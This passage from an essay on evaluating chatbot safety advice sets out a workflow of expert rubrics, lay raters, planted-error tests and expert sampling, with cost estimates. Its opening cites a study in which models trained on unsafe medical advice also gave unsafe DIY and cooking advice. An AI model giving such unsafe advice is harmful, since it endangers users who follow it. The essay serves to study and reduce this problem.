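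The damage can also spread to other subjects. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five open models on unsafe medical advice, and the models then also gave unsafe advice on do-it-yourself (DIY) jobs and cooking. The more often a model gave unsafe medical answers, the more often it gave unsafe DIY answers, and the relationship was nearly the same across models. Limiting the training to a model's later layers reduced the spread.

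Those training answers were deliberately unsafe. A few missed errors among thousands of sound answers would probably have a much smaller effect, though the study did not measure this. Still, a developer who uses ratings for training should include more than the direct harm in $L$, because a bad medical label may also affect advice on other subjects.

### A workable procedure

Under the rule, having an expert read every answer is worth the expense only if the stakes are high or bad answers are fairly common. The ratings can draw on most of the expert's knowledge for less money if lay raters read the answers and experts control the rating standard.

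**Experts write the reference answers and rubrics.** Szymanski and colleagues recommend doing this before seeing any of the model's answers. An expert who has just read a fluent answer may base the criteria on it and forget to include things it left out. Experts should then look at some real answers and add criteria for mistakes they did not expect. Some hazards already have a reference, such as the *Emergency Response Guidebook* for chemical spills. Comparing GPT-4o's answer about a fire involving sodium superoxide with the guidebook showed that the answer had left out the risk of containers exploding in the heat.

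**Lay raters score against the rubric and may abstain.** *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar procedure. Its annotators, who had relevant backgrounds, were encouraged to report unclear criteria and cases they found hard to judge, and a third annotator settled large disagreements. Google, by contrast, told its raters not to skip specialised prompts. Raters who abstain should get the same pay, or few will abstain. Even then, raters won't abstain when they feel sure of a wrong judgement, as with the open garage door.

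**The developer can test each rater with planted errors.** The developer mixes in sound answers and answers with known faults, then records what each rater flags. This gives a detection rate and a false alarm rate, from which the developer can calculate d′. The planted answers should cover every kind of fault, because a rater who notices wrong distances may still overlook missing warnings.

Measuring a rater's detection rate accurately takes more than a handful of planted errors. If a rater catches 16 of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 72% to 88%. The detection rate also helps to estimate how many bad answers raters missed. If a group with a detection rate of 65% finds 26 bad answers, there were probably about 40 in total.

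*JudgmentBench* (2026) similarly created outputs of deliberately different quality and tested whether annotators could recover the intended order. General differences in quality are easier to create than realistic hazards, though, and planted errors can only include faults that somebody has thought of.

**Experts check the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest.** The sample is meant to find what both the rubric and the raters missed. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) shows how a few expert labels can correct a cheaper judge. An LLM judge compared two sets of answers to 179 questions and found that one covered 10.0 percentage points more of the required content. Experts labelled 22 of the questions, chosen at random, and the researchers used the differences between the experts and the judge to adjust the result for all 179. The adjusted gain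 was 15.5 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.9 to 33.0. The expert labels broadly supported the judge's finding, but 22 questions were too few to settle the size of the gain.

This procedure can save a lot of money. Suppose lay raters score 10,000 answers, of which 200 are bad. With a rubric, they catch 70% of the bad answers and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. Experts would then check the 630 flagged answers and a 5% sample of the unflagged ones, which is about 470 more. At $15 per answer, the expert checks would cost $16,500, compared with $150,000 for having experts check everything.

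The cheaper method also misses more bad answers. If experts recognise 80% of the bad answers they read, they would confirm about 114 of the 200, but they would find 160 if they read everything. Each of the extra 46 would cost about $2,900 to find. That may be too much for advice about sore throats, but it could easily be worth it when the advice is about generators or gas leaks.

### Cost, delay and scarce experts

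Rubrics take time as well as money. In *JudgmentBench*, annotators took a median of 4.73 minutes to apply an expert's rubric and 1.92 minutes to choose between two outputs. The choices also recovered the intended order of quality far better, with a rank correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.15 for the rubrics. A second measure showed a smaller gap, with win rates of 67% for the choices and 54% for the rubrics.

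This is a good reason to use side-by-side choices to judge clarity and general quality. They are much less suitable for judging safety, because the better of two answers may still be deadly. If one answer recommends an open garage and the other a porch, a rater can choose correctly and the developer still has no safe answer. *JudgmentBench* tested broad differences in quality, so it does not show that people would spot one fatal sentence by comparing two otherwise good answers. A safety rubric could be short, covering only the few points on which a mistake could kill someone.

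Most of the experts' work comes before release, so users do not wait for it, and the advice on common household hazards changes slowly. Delay is more of a problem for new products and unusual questions, which have no rubric yet. Until one exists, the chatbot can use fixed passages from official instructions. For a gas leak, CPSC tells people to leave at once without touching lights or phones and to call the gas authorities from outside. After a flood, it tells them to have a qualified professional or utility representative inspect the house before they use any appliances.

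The hardest objection to relying on experts is that they are scarce. Surana and colleagues relied on a first responder to check their automated judge, and there may be few gas engineers willing to rate chatbot advice. One reply is to train other people. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) found that carefully selected and trained annotators could match professionals at judging explanations. But its tasks included reading comprehension and essay scoring, where most of the information a rater needs is in the text. Similar training should help lay raters apply a rubric accurately, but it is unlikely to teach them which warning is missing from advice about a boiler.

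Asking less of each expert helps more. A gas engineer could spend two days writing rubrics for the 20 most common questions about gas, and those rubrics could guide thousands of ratings. After that, the engineer would only need to review flagged answers and samples, and update the rubrics. If a developer can't get even that much expert help, lay raters can still report whether the answers are clear, but their approval should not count as evidence that the advice is safe.
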